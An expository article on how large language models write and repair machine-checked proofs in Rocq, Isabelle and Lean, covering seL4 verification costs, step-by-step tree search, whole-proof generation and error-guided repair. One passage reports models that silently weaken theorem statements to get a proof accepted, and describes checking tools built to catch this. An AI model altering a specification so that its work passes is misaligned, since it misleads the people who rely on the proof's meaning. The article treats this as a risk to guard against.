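# Writing and repairing formal proofs with large language models

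## How proof assistants check software, and why proofs are costly

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user states a claim in a formal language and builds an argument for it step by step. The program accepts the argument only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. The claim can be about numbers or geometry, but it can also be about software. For example, a user might prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates, or that an operating system never lets one application write into another's memory without permission. The most important proof assistants for software are Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and Lean.

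Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Engineers have still verified relatively little software this way because people have had to write the proofs, which tend to be many times longer than the program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of that writing. To judge their proofs, readers need to know what a proof assistant checks and what must be taken on trust.

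### A proof that n + 0 = n

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*, introduce Rocq with a textbook theorem: for every natural number n, n + 0 = n. This looks too obvious to need a proof. It needs one because of how Rocq defines numbers and addition. A natural number is either 0 or S n', the successor of another natural number n', so that 2 is S (S 0). Addition takes its left-hand argument apart:

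- 0 + m = m
- S n' + m = S (n' + m)

Rocq can therefore compute that 0 + n is n. It can't do the same for n + 0, because n is unknown and neither equation applies. The textbook chapter *Induction* deliberately shows two failed attempts to prove that n + 0 is n. Asking Rocq to simplify n + 0 does nothing. Splitting n into the cases 0 and S n' proves the case for 0 but leaves the same problem with n', which is also unknown. Induction solves this by proving the claim for 0, then proving that if it holds for n', it also holds for S n'.

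```
Theorem add_0_r : forall n:nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [ | n' IHn'].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite -> IHn'. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The top line is the statement. The proof script below it is a sequence of tactics, which are commands that turn a goal into simpler goals or prove it outright. After each tactic, Rocq displays what remains to be proved.

| Command | Goals still open afterwards |
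|---|---|
| `Proof` | n + 0 = n, for every n |
| `induction n` | 0 + 0 = 0; and S n' + 0 = S n', with the assumption IHn' that n' + 0 = n' |
| `reflexivity` | S n' + 0 = S n' |
| `simpl` | S (n' + 0) = S n' |
| `rewrite -> IHn'` | S n' = S n' |
| `reflexivity` | none |
| `Qed` | the kernel accepts the proof, and Rocq records the theorem |

The tactic `reflexivity` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing, `simpl` applies the defining equations of addition, and `rewrite` uses a known equation to replace one expression with another. According to the Rocq Prover manual, tactics build the actual proof, called the proof term, in the background. At `Qed`, a small component called the kernel checks whether the finished term proves exactly the statement on the top line. If it does not, Rocq reports an error and no later proof can use the theorem.

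### From numbers to programs

The same procedure works for software. A programmer can write the program in Rocq and extract it to a language such as OCaml, or describe an existing program's language inside Rocq and reason about the program there. Either way, the proof needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The specification for a sorting function might require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input.

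Longer proofs use lemmas, which are smaller theorems proved along the way. For instance, the proof that n + m = m + n again uses induction, and the case n = 0 reduces to m = m + 0, which is `add_0_r` with its two sides swapped. A fact used this way is a premise of the new proof, and choosing premises is a good part of the work. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes users having to name the right ones from libraries of hundreds of thousands.

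Programs that change memory need a different form of statement. Verifiers often write it as {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before command C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. seL4 grants access through tokens called capabilities. In the example theorem, if memory contains no dangling pointers before the system swaps two valid capabilities, it contains none afterwards.

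Such theorems are laborious to prove because any piece of code might write anywhere in memory. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a scheduler queue stored as a linked list. The proof must show that the queue's own functions keep the list intact and that no other pointer operation in the operating-system kernel damages it.

Separation logic is a logic for reasoning about one region of memory at a time. Suppose cell x holds 1 and cell y holds 2. In separation logic this is written x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2, where the star means that the two cells are distinct. To verify a command that stores 5 in x, it is enough to write a proof about x alone, because the frame rule then establishes that y still holds 2. Under this rule, if {P} C {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, for any R that mentions no program variable C assigns to. Here P is x ↦ 1, Q is x ↦ 5 and R is y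 ↦ 2. The proof about x would be no longer if there were a thousand other cells in place of y.

### Hammers, and verifiers that rely on a solver

Proof assistants had automation well before language models. A hammer is a tool that tries to prove a goal automatically, and Zhu and colleagues describe its three stages. Given the goal m = m + 0, it would first select premises that look relevant, ideally including `add_0_r`. It would then translate the goal and premises into the language of an external automatic prover. If the prover succeeds, the hammer records which premises the prover used and rebuilds a proof that the kernel can check.

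The rebuilding stage exists because the designers did not want to trust the external prover. In *Sledgehammer*, Paulson (2022) recalls the development of the best-known hammer, Isabelle's. His team could not convert the external provers' output into Isabelle proofs, so they used those provers only to find out whether a proof existed and which facts it needed. A weaker prover inside Isabelle then found the proof again from that short list of facts. The early version's translation was faulty, and Sledgehammer regularly returned "proofs" that would not run, which wasted people's time but did not put false theorems into Isabelle.

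Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, divide the work differently between user and tool. The programmer annotates the code with conditions that should hold before and after each function and on each pass through a loop. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover. The solver has arithmetic and similar theories built in, so a Dafny user does not have to prove n + 0 = n. If the solver fails on something harder, the user usually has no proof state to work through with tactics, and instead adds intermediate assertions or lemmas and runs the tool again.

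This is often much quicker than writing tactics, but in normal use no small kernel rechecks the solver's answer. The solver is a large program, and a bug in it can make the verification result wrong. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in one popular solver that could invalidate the verification of zero-knowledge programs, a kind of cryptographic software. A hammer may call the same solver, but the kernel still checks the final proof.

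### What the kernel protects, and what it does not

Like Sledgehammer's external provers, a language model that writes proofs does not have to be trusted for the results to be sound. He and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities, whose human-written proof takes three steps. Both models identified the right kind of proof, but they misapplied seL4's main tactic for reasoning about programs and cited lemmas that do not exist. The attempts took about a minute of computation per model, and Isabelle rejected them, so no false theorem entered the library.

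The kernel checks whatever tactics and models produce, so it is acceptable for tactics to be buggy and for models to guess wildly. The Rocq manual calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, which means keeping the part that must be trusted small and well delimited, however complicated the rest becomes. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* argues for it in a setting without AI, where a computer receives a program from a stranger together with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient has to trust only the checker, not the stranger, so the checker should be small, simple and readable.

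A proof can be correct even though the statement it proves is not the one intended. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires the output to be in ascending order but omits the requirement that it contain the same elements as the input. A function that always returns the empty list then satisfies the specification, and the kernel will accept a correct proof that it does. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended.

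A theorem can be misstated by mistake, but a language model told to finish a proof may also change the theorem if that is easier. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026), by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, mentions models that "silently weaken theorem statements". The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. The tool requires the theorem and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, and it rejects any axiom that the user has not permitted. Someone still has to read the trusted copy and decide whether it states the intended theorem.

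The specification is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. For seL4 in 2009, that base included the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, describes on the blog microkerneldude how a later proof about the compiled machine code removed the C compiler from the base. The proof assistant's kernel is also part of the base, and kernels have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted.

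### What seL4 cost and what it bought

The seL4 microkernel is the standard example of how much work such proofs take. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and Klein and colleagues put the proof at about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into tools, libraries and a formal model of C that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof specific to seL4. Designing and programming the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

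Counts of the seL4 proof's length vary with what they include. According to He and colleagues, it has over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. Klein and colleagues count 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and some tool-generated proofs. Without the libraries, the count is 165,000 lines, or nearly 20 lines of proof per line of C. That ratio is high even for this field. Bayazıt and colleagues cite 8.9 lines of proof per line of code for a verified Haskell library.

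The seL4 team wrote three descriptions of the system, each more detailed than the one before. For the scheduler, the abstract specification requires only that the system pick some runnable thread or the idle thread. The executable specification fixes a policy of taking threads in turn by priority, and the C code implements that policy with pointers and arrays. The team then proved that each later description refines the one before it. Roughly, this means that whenever the detailed system takes a step from state s to state s', and s corresponds to an abstract state σ, the abstract system must have a step from σ to some σ' that corresponds to s'.

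Linking the executable specification to the abstract one took eight person-years, and linking the C code to the executable specification took less than three. About 80% of the effort in those eight person-years went into invariants, which are facts such as "every reference points to an object of the right type" that must hold before and after every system call. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* jokes that the field's dominant method has been "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". Heiser's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives labour as the main reason verification is expensive.

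The first benefit the team got for this money was finding bugs in the C code. Internal use and a port to another processor had revealed 16 before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof revealed 144 more. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or code that nobody had updated after a change, and many could have crashed the system or opened a security hole.

The finished theorem guarantees that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows, no matter what the applications running on it do, even hostile ones. Therefore, provided the assumptions hold, seL4 never dereferences a null pointer, never enters an infinite loop and always returns from a system call. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that the code now has precisely the same bugs as its specification, but they reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier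 to reason about.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. This is the project's own count, but it is more persuasive because people did find defects in unverified configurations of seL4 over the same years, along with small ones in every category of code or assumption that the proofs leave out. The same developers, with the same habits, wrote both the verified and unverified code, so care and skill alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

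Whether that is worth 20 person-years depends on the alternative. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second system of this kind would need about eight person-years for code and proof together, twice what they would expect for an ordinary system with no assurance. Heiser estimated in 2016 that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software. Even double is more than most software budgets have ever allowed, but the range was already well below the cost of traditional high-assurance certification.

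### Two things called repair

Proofs need more work after they are finished, because software changes. When the seL4 team added a system call that merely batches existing ones, design and programming took a day and the proof took less than a week. Another change, which introduced single-use capabilities for replying to a message, touched under 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the system. Re-verification took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort. Repair after change means fixing a proof that used to work. A proof can also break when the program stays the same. If someone renames the lemma `add_0_r`, every script that cites the old name fails. Bayazıt and colleagues had to run part of their study on a 2019 version of Rocq because most of the code in one of their two projects no longer works on later versions.

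Researchers also use "repair" for fixing a failed attempt before any valid proof exists. In this error-guided repair, a model writes an attempt, the proof assistant rejects it with an error message, and the model uses the message to revise it. This does not always help. He and colleagues fed Isabelle's errors back to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 for several rounds and still got no valid proof about swapping capabilities. But in zoep's account, it helped Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof about CertiRocq in about four days. The model worked as an agent that could run the compiler itself, and it received occasional hints in plain English when it got stuck.

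Repairing a proof after a change starts from an old proof that the kernel once accepted and a record of what changed, and much of the old argument may still work. Correcting a failed proof of a new theorem starts with only the attempt and the error message. In practice the two tasks overlap, since whoever repairs an old proof will usually get the first few corrections wrong and have to read the errors.

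## Predicting one proof step at a time: search on the seL4 kernel

A language model that writes a whole proof at once gets no feedback until the end, so it has to predict the proof state after every tactic. This is easy for n + 0 = n, but in seL4 one tactic can leave several new goals about the contents of memory, and none of them appear in the proof script. With step prediction, the model reads the current goals and proposes only the next step. The proof assistant runs that step and returns the resulting goals, so the model doesn't have to guess them. Most proposals fail, so a search program records the states reached so far and decides where to continue.

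Proverbot9001 predicted tactics for Rocq one at a time, using machine-learning methods that predate today's models. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces the language-model version of this approach to OpenAI's GPT-f (2020), which worked in Metamath, a proof language for mathematics. COPRA (2023) used GPT-4 without further training and put error messages and retrieved lemmas into its prompt. Rango, a later system, also retrieved earlier proofs similar to the current one.

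These systems mostly produced proofs for isolated mathematical problems or smaller pieces of software. In July 2026, at OSDI, a leading operating systems conference, He and colleagues presented a system that applies step prediction to seL4. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

### The search loop

The theorem about swapping capabilities shows what the model has to produce. The human proof first unfolds the definition of the swap operation. It then runs `wp`, seL4's tactic for working backwards through a program to find what must hold before each command, and gives it the lemma `set_cap_valid_objs`. Even someone good at logic will struggle to find this proof without knowing both `wp` and the lemma's name.

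The search for such a proof starts from the theorem's initial proof state and repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a proof state and proposes 128 candidate steps. It does not see how the search got there.
2. Isabelle runs each candidate and either returns a new proof state or an error.
3. The program tries to mend the rejected candidates with simple rules and runs them again.
4. It discards any new state that duplicates an old one or that it can show to be false.
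5. It scores the remaining states, adds them to a queue, picks up to five of the best and starts again.

If a state has no goals left, the path that led to it is a complete proof. If the budget runs out first, the program passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, which has 60 seconds to finish the proof. Running Sledgehammer at every state would be too slow.

The rules for mending steps are crude. If the model chose an unsuitable tactic, the program combines the premises the model cited with each of the 12 most common tactics. If the model cited a lemma that doesn't exist, the program takes the 128 facts that look most relevant to the goal and tries the three whose names are spelled most like the one cited. Mending helps most when none of the model's initial proposals work. This happened for 77 theorems, and mended steps led to proofs of about a quarter of them.

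The program looks for false states with two tools that come with Isabelle. QuickCheck tests a goal on random values, and Nitpick searches systematically for small counterexamples. If a bad step left the goal n + 1 = n, for instance, the program could abandon it after trying n = 0. In the search for a proof about overflow in signed machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and more than half of the other states had counterexamples, which left roughly 2,250 worth exploring. He and colleagues found that looking for counterexamples saves time but does not directly raise the number of theorems proved.

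### Why long proofs score badly

The program ranks each state by the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the steps that led to it. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which gives the same order and avoids extremely small numbers. Best-first search expands the unexplored state with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree.

Suppose one path has steps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and another has steps with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.27, so the search expands the first path and keeps the second in the queue. If every next step on the first path has a probability below 0.9, all the resulting products fall below 0.27 and the search returns to the second path.

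This example also shows why long proofs score poorly. No step has a probability above 1, so adding a step can't raise the product and nearly always lowers it. Twelve steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.28, which is lower than the 0.30 for the two-step path with 0.6 and 0.5, even though each of the twelve steps is more probable than either of those two. With plain products, the search therefore keeps returning to short paths.

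To correct for this, He and colleagues divide the sum of the logarithms by L^α, where L is the length of the path and α sets the strength of the correction. They use α = 1, which amounts to averaging over the steps:

| Step probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms | Sum divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −0.65 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.216 | −1.53 | −0.51 |

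The two-step paths keep their order because both sums are divided by the same number. When the second path gains a third step with probability 0.8, its sum is the worst in the table but its average is the best, so the search now continues from that path.

With averaging, however, a path can keep a good score by adding likely steps that don't advance the proof. With or without averaging, the score only measures how much the steps resemble those in the training proofs, not how close a state is to being proved.

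### Training and results on seL4

He and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B, on 26,081 seL4 theorems. They replayed each human proof in Isabelle and recorded the proof state before every step, which gave 181,887 pairs of a state and the step an expert took there. Each theorem yields about seven such examples, compared with one when training on whole proofs. The models are small because the search calls them constantly. Using the DeepSeek or GPT-4o API instead cost about $4.10 per theorem.

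The validation set (1,115 theorems) and the test set (1,077) are random samples from the same body of proofs as the training data. The test-hard set has 852 theorems from three parts of seL4 that were excluded entirely from the training data. It is the most informative of the three because neighbouring lemmas in a project like seL4 often have similar proofs, and a random sample will contain many neighbours of training theorems.

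| Method | Theorems proved | Success rate overall | Success rate on test-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene: GPT-4o writes whole proofs | 156 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Isabelle's basic automatic tactics | 164 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| FVEL: a fine-tuned 7B model writes whole proofs | 219 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 1,124 | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Step search with the 1.7B model | 1,965 | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| Step search with the 7B model | 2,167 | 77.6% | 69.8% |

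These rates cover only theorems that were "still valid", and the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. He and colleagues list 692 failures for the 7B model, which would make its overall rate 76%. They report 89.0% for the test set, but their counts of 811 proved and 199 unproved theorems give 80%. None of this affects the ranking. Search with the 7B model proves nearly twice as many theorems as Sledgehammer, and it still does well on parts of seL4 that were not in its training data.

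The seL4 proofs are public, so the models might have memorised some, but memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of the search's success. Even among proofs of one or two lines, where there are few ways to write the proof, only 16.7% matched the human version, and longer proofs were less similar. For one theorem about memory faults, the human proof is a single compound command that relies on five purpose-built lemmas. The search found a 29-step proof that used none of them. Isabelle's kernel accepts both proofs, though a maintainer would much prefer the short one.

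The length of the human proofs gives a rough idea of how much work this would save. The theorems that the system proved account for only 36% of the lines in those proofs, compared with 15% for Sledgehammer, because the system mostly succeeds on theorems with short proofs. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also give a much higher figure, an 80% saving in proof-writing effort. They gave the system the first part of each human proof and measured how little it needed to finish alone. This measure weights every theorem equally, so a one-line lemma that the system proves unaided counts as much as a theorem that takes an expert a week. Supplying the first half of every human proof raised the success rate only from 77.6% to 79.2%, and supplying 90% raised it to 86.0%, so when the system fails on its own, a good start from an expert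 rarely lets it finish. The 36% is probably the better guide to the labour saved.

### Which parts of the system matter

Training on seL4 proofs contributed the most. Without it or Sledgehammer, the search proved 0.0% of theorems with the 7B model and 0.1% with the smaller one. The training raised these rates to 59.8% and 57.1%.

Adding Sledgehammer at the end raises the share of theorems the 7B model proves from 59.8% to 77.6%. Sledgehammer alone proves only 40.3%, so the two complement each other. In one example, the model split a claim about capabilities into cases by type, and Sledgehammer then proved each remaining case in one line.

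He and colleagues also tried a larger general model, DeepSeek v3.2, on a random sample of 200 theorems. It proved 5.5% when it wrote whole proofs and 12.5% with tree search. Retrieving relevant lemmas and similar proof steps raised this to 33.0%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52.0%. The full system with its small trained model proved 70.0% of the same sample. Knowledge of the seL4 library therefore helped more than search alone.

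The training carried over to other Isabelle projects to varying degrees. On a model of the x86 processor, which is similar in subject to seL4, the system proved 65% of theorems and Sledgehammer proved 33%. On a verified SAT solver, the rates were 55% and 48%.

### Invented lemmas and premise retrieval

For the 241 validation theorems that the system failed to prove, it tried 7.77 million steps, about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 70% of these steps. Of the rejected steps, 60% cited a fact that does not exist or is not available at that point in the project, and another 18% were well-formed but did not fit the goal.

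On the test and test-hard sets, fewer than 4% of the failed searches stopped within ten steps of the start, and 72% went more than 30 steps deep. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the searches were making real progress when they ran out of budget. Some may instead have been adding steps without getting closer to a proof, since most of the human proofs are no more than ten lines long and the averaged score does little to discourage long runs of plausible steps. Sledgehammer could not finish any of the 241 validation failures, which also suggests that many of these searches were not close to a proof.

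Some of the theorems may have been impossible to prove as given. In 23 of the 241 searches, the program found a state with a genuine counterexample. He and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's makers lost an assumption when they extracted the theorem. But a wrong step can also turn a true goal into a false one, so 23 is best treated as an upper limit.

The obvious remedy for invented lemma names is premise retrieval: searching the library for relevant lemmas and putting their names and statements in the prompt. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a two-stage version for Isabelle. A small neural network turns the goal and every lemma into lists of numbers, so a program can quickly find the lemmas whose numbers are closest to the goal's. A slower network then reads the goal together with each of the top candidates and reorders the candidates. Both networks learn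 from successful proofs, with the lemmas a proof used as good matches and those it did not use as bad ones.

He et al. chose not to rely on retrieval in their main system. They argue that when developers add a new module to seL4, the library often contains no comparable proof, and that irrelevant results can make the model's output worse. But their own experiment with DeepSeek supports retrieval, which raised its result from 12.5% to 33.0%, a larger gain than tree search gave. A model trained on the library may need retrieval less, but the rate of invented names suggests it still needs some.

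Retrieval can fail when two proofs follow the same plan but have few words in common. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how proof states change from one step to the next. A proof about threads and a proof about memory might both unfold a definition, simplify, and apply a lemma about an invariant, and the system tries to find such matches. On seL4 theorems, it beat Selene and Rango in nearly every setting, by up to 26 percentage points. Its advantage was clearest with weaker models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and with GPT-4.1 it did not beat the best competitor in one setting.

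### Beam search and learned value estimates

Best-first search keeps every state it has not ruled out, so its queue can grow very long. Beam search keeps a fixed number of states at each depth and permanently drops the rest. It needs less computation and suits the small goals and ordinary laptops Hou had in mind. His prover ranks states by how many goals remain open and breaks ties in favor of shorter scripts.

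Counting open goals is a poor guide for some proofs. In the proof that n + 0 = n, `induction` is the right step, but it turns one goal into two, so the resulting state ranks below states with one open goal. If those states fill the beam, beam search drops it permanently, whereas best-first search would keep it in the queue.

A more ambitious approach is to train a network to estimate how much of the proof is left. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built an open, small-scale prover that closely follows AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics. Their network estimates a state's value as minus the depth of the proof still needed. After `induction`, the case for 0 needs one more tactic and the case for S n' needs three. Because both cases need proofs, the deeper one determines the value, and an accurate network would return −3. The value before `induction` was −4, so by this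 measure the step is progress, even though it increased the number of goals.

Monte Carlo tree search uses these values. Starting at the theorem, it moves down the tree, picking a tactic at each state by weighing the estimated value, the model's probability and how often it has tried that branch. When it reaches the end of a branch, it runs new tactics, estimates the values of the resulting states and updates the estimates along the path back to the theorem. A branch with a high model probability can therefore lose priority as evidence builds that it is a dead end, which the sum of log-probabilities does not allow for. Because the search treats the goals separately, it can also spend more effort on the harder one.

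It is still unclear whether this is worth the extra complexity. Hou tried Monte Carlo tree search and dropped it because it was much slower than beam search. Kripner and Straka cite a finding from BFS-Prover, a larger prover for Lean, that simple best-first search can do better when the model proposing the steps is strong. They consider the question open for provers that have a trained value network and can work on goals separately. None of these studies compared the three methods on seL4 with the same model.

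### Learning from checked proofs

He and colleagues trained only on human proofs, but a prover can also learn from its own. In expert iteration, the prover attempts a large set of theorems, trains on the proofs that the checker accepts, and tries again. It learns from proofs found by long search which steps to try first, so it can reach harder theorems in the next round. Reinforcement learning is the broader method of training on rewards, which here depend on whether the checker accepts the proof and, in AlphaProof's case, on how short it is. The value network learns from the same attempts.

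AlphaProof is the best-known example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines Lean with a method derived from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, and the system then learned by trying to prove them (Nature Asia, 2025). AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). For hard problems, AlphaProof also continued training while it worked on them.

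NanoProof describes the ordinary training loop in more detail. The program favours theorems that the prover can sometimes prove, since the prover learns little from those it always or never proves. Before adding a proof to the training data, the program tries removing steps one at a time and checks whether the proof still works without each one. In one typical run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

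Much of this should work for software. Isabelle and Rocq can check a proof about an operating-system kernel as strictly as Lean checks one about numbers. The human proofs that He and colleagues replayed also show how many steps remained at each state, which a value network needs to learn. The researchers mention training on the system's own successful searches as future work.

The supply of theorems is a bigger difficulty. AlphaProof had 80 million statements, while the seL4 dataset has 29,125. Errors in automatically translating a mathematical problem hardly matter for training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a correct proof to learn from. New statements about seL4, however, have to use its own definitions, and many would be trivial or false. The intermediate goals from failed searches are one possible source, since they are already well-formed statements about the real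 system, and the counterexample tools can remove some of the false ones.

Checking is also slow. In one part of the seL4 proof, a single step took over a minute before He and colleagues added caching, and reinforcement learning can require millions of steps. Checking also has to be strict, because a prover that trains on whatever its checker accepts could learn to produce invalid proofs. Kripner and Straka found that the interface through which they ran Lean sometimes accepted such proofs, so they export every finished proof and verify it again separately.

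### A second seL4 study, and why the scores do not compare

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, also trained a 7B model on seL4 but did not use step search. To avoid querying Isabelle after every step, they trained the model to explain, alongside each step, how it changes the goals. They generated about 200,000 such explanations with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the open model they then trained. Their system, AutoReal, writes the whole proof at once, and Isabelle checks only the finished script.

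AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.7%) with up to 256 attempts each, and 37.1% with five attempts each. The share of theorems proved varied across the project, from 72% in a file about system descriptions to 28% in a file that links the C code to its specification.

For each theorem, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a list of the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On 105 of the theorems, the original model proved one without the list and six with it. Training with explanations raised those numbers to 24 and 57. Developers working on a new theorem would not have such a list, because choosing the lemmas is part of the work.

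| | Step search | AutoReal |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems tested | About 2,800: two random samples and three unseen parts of seL4 | 660: every theorem in ten selected files |
| Lemmas | The model has to recall them | Supplied from the human proof |
| Output | One step at a time | A whole proof |
| Limit per theorem | Tens of thousands of steps, then Sledgehammer | 256 proofs |
| Proved | 77.6% | 51.7% |

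AutoReal and the step search were tested on different theorems. AutoReal had a major advantage in its inputs, while the step search had far more computation and Sledgehammer's help. The last row therefore doesn't show that step search is 26 points better. Selene's results show how much the choice of theorems can matter. Its developers reported a 27% success rate with GPT-4 on 340 theorems they had selected. When He and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o on their own test sets, it proved 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that direct comparison with earlier work is difficult, but they still present their 51.7% as an improvement on Selene's 27%. A fair comparison would require running AutoReal and the step search on the test-hard theorems with the same lemmas and computing budget.

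### Letting an agent choose the branch

In all the searches described so far, a formula decides which state to expand. Yao replaced the formula with a language model. A parent agent reads reports on what has been tried and chooses a direction, and subagents then look up lemmas and attempt the proof. Yao tested this on 423 tasks in Lean, each asking for a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. The tasks are self-contained and much smaller than seL4, so the results can't be compared with the seL4 scores either.

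The relevant baseline for tree search is a single agent that looks up lemmas and keeps correcting its attempts. With GPT-5.4, a mid-range OpenAI model from early 2026, and 50 model calls per task, the single agent solved 95.0% of tasks. Yao's first tree search, which branched on partial proofs much as He and colleagues' does, solved 67.8%.

The run records suggest that this happened because each new subagent received the partial proof but not the lemma searches behind it, so it repeated them. Subagents made more than 11 searches for each proof they submitted, compared with about five for the single agent. Yao then changed the design so that a new branch inherits the complete history of an earlier one, including its searches and failed attempts. This version solved 88.2%. On the hardest group of tasks, it led the single agent for much of the run, apparently because it could switch strategy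 sooner, but the single agent finished ahead, with 87% solved compared with 73%.

This bears on step search's basic assumption that a model needs only the current proof state to choose the next step. He and colleagues show their model only that state because, logically, nothing else affects which steps are valid. That works well for a small model trained on pairs of states and steps. But a stronger model can also use the history, which records which lemmas exist and which approaches have already failed. The developers of Aria, an agent for Rocq's Iris library, go further and argue that step search is unnecessary.

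None of these studies tested a tool-using agent on the seL4 test sets. He and colleagues tried the leading models of late 2025 on one theorem, with error messages but without access to Isabelle or the library. They suggest having a large model break a long proof into parts and small models search for the individual steps. That might help with theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines, which their system handles worst.

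## Writing a whole proof and correcting it from the error message: Baldur and its successors

A model that writes a whole proof at once can still use the proof assistant's error messages to correct the proof. This method, error-guided repair, goes back to *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023), a system for Isabelle.

### Baldur's two models

Baldur consists of two fine-tuned copies of Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematics. The generation model reads a theorem statement and writes a complete proof. If Isabelle rejects the proof, the repair model reads the statement, the failed proof and the error message, and writes another complete proof.

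One test theorem concerns a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The theorem is that applying f to a sum over a set A gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. In one attempt, Baldur began with induction on A. Isabelle's usual induction over sets requires A to be finite, which the theorem does not assume, so Isabelle returned "Unable to figure out induct rule" and pointed to line 1. The repair model can identify the choice of induction as the fault from this message. In another attempt, the generation model used an induction rule that covers finite and infinite sets, and proved the theorem in two lines. Sledgehammer cannot find this proof because it does not do induction.

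To train the repair model, the researchers needed failed proofs, which proof libraries do not contain. They ran the generation model once on each theorem in its own training set and kept the proofs that Isabelle rejected. Each training example had the statement, the failed proof and the error message as input, and the original human proof as the target, so nobody had to correct the failed proofs by hand. But the human proof might have little in common with the failed one, so the model learned to use the failed proof and error message to write a new proof rather than to make the smallest change that works.

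The main competitor at the time was Thor, which combined step search with Sledgehammer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, ran Sledgehammer on the proof states in their training data. Where it succeeded, they replaced the human's next step with a special marker, so the model learned when to call Sledgehammer and leave the choice of premises to it. Both systems were tested on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large Isabelle library. The results are now mainly of historical interest:

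| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% |
| Baldur, 16 whole proofs | 34.8% |
| Baldur, 8 whole proofs and a repair of each failure | 36.3% |
| Step search without Sledgehammer | 39.0% |
| Baldur, 64 whole proofs | 40.7% |
| Baldur, 64 whole proofs, with the preceding lines of the file | 47.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% |
| Thor or Baldur (with the preceding lines) | 65.7% |

With 64 attempts, whole-proof writing did about as well as step search and used roughly a sixth of the AI chip time. Repair raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points for the same number of model calls. First and colleagues also trained a repair model to which they gave the failed proof but not the error message. It did no better than fresh attempts, so the gain seems to come from the message.

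Showing the model the preceding lines of the file helped much more than repair did. The researchers inspected five of the proofs that succeeded with this context, and in three of them the model had copied and adapted a nearby proof.

### Why repeated attempts run out

Suppose a model proves a theorem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 0.96. By this calculation, even a poor model would be enough as long as checking takes little compute.

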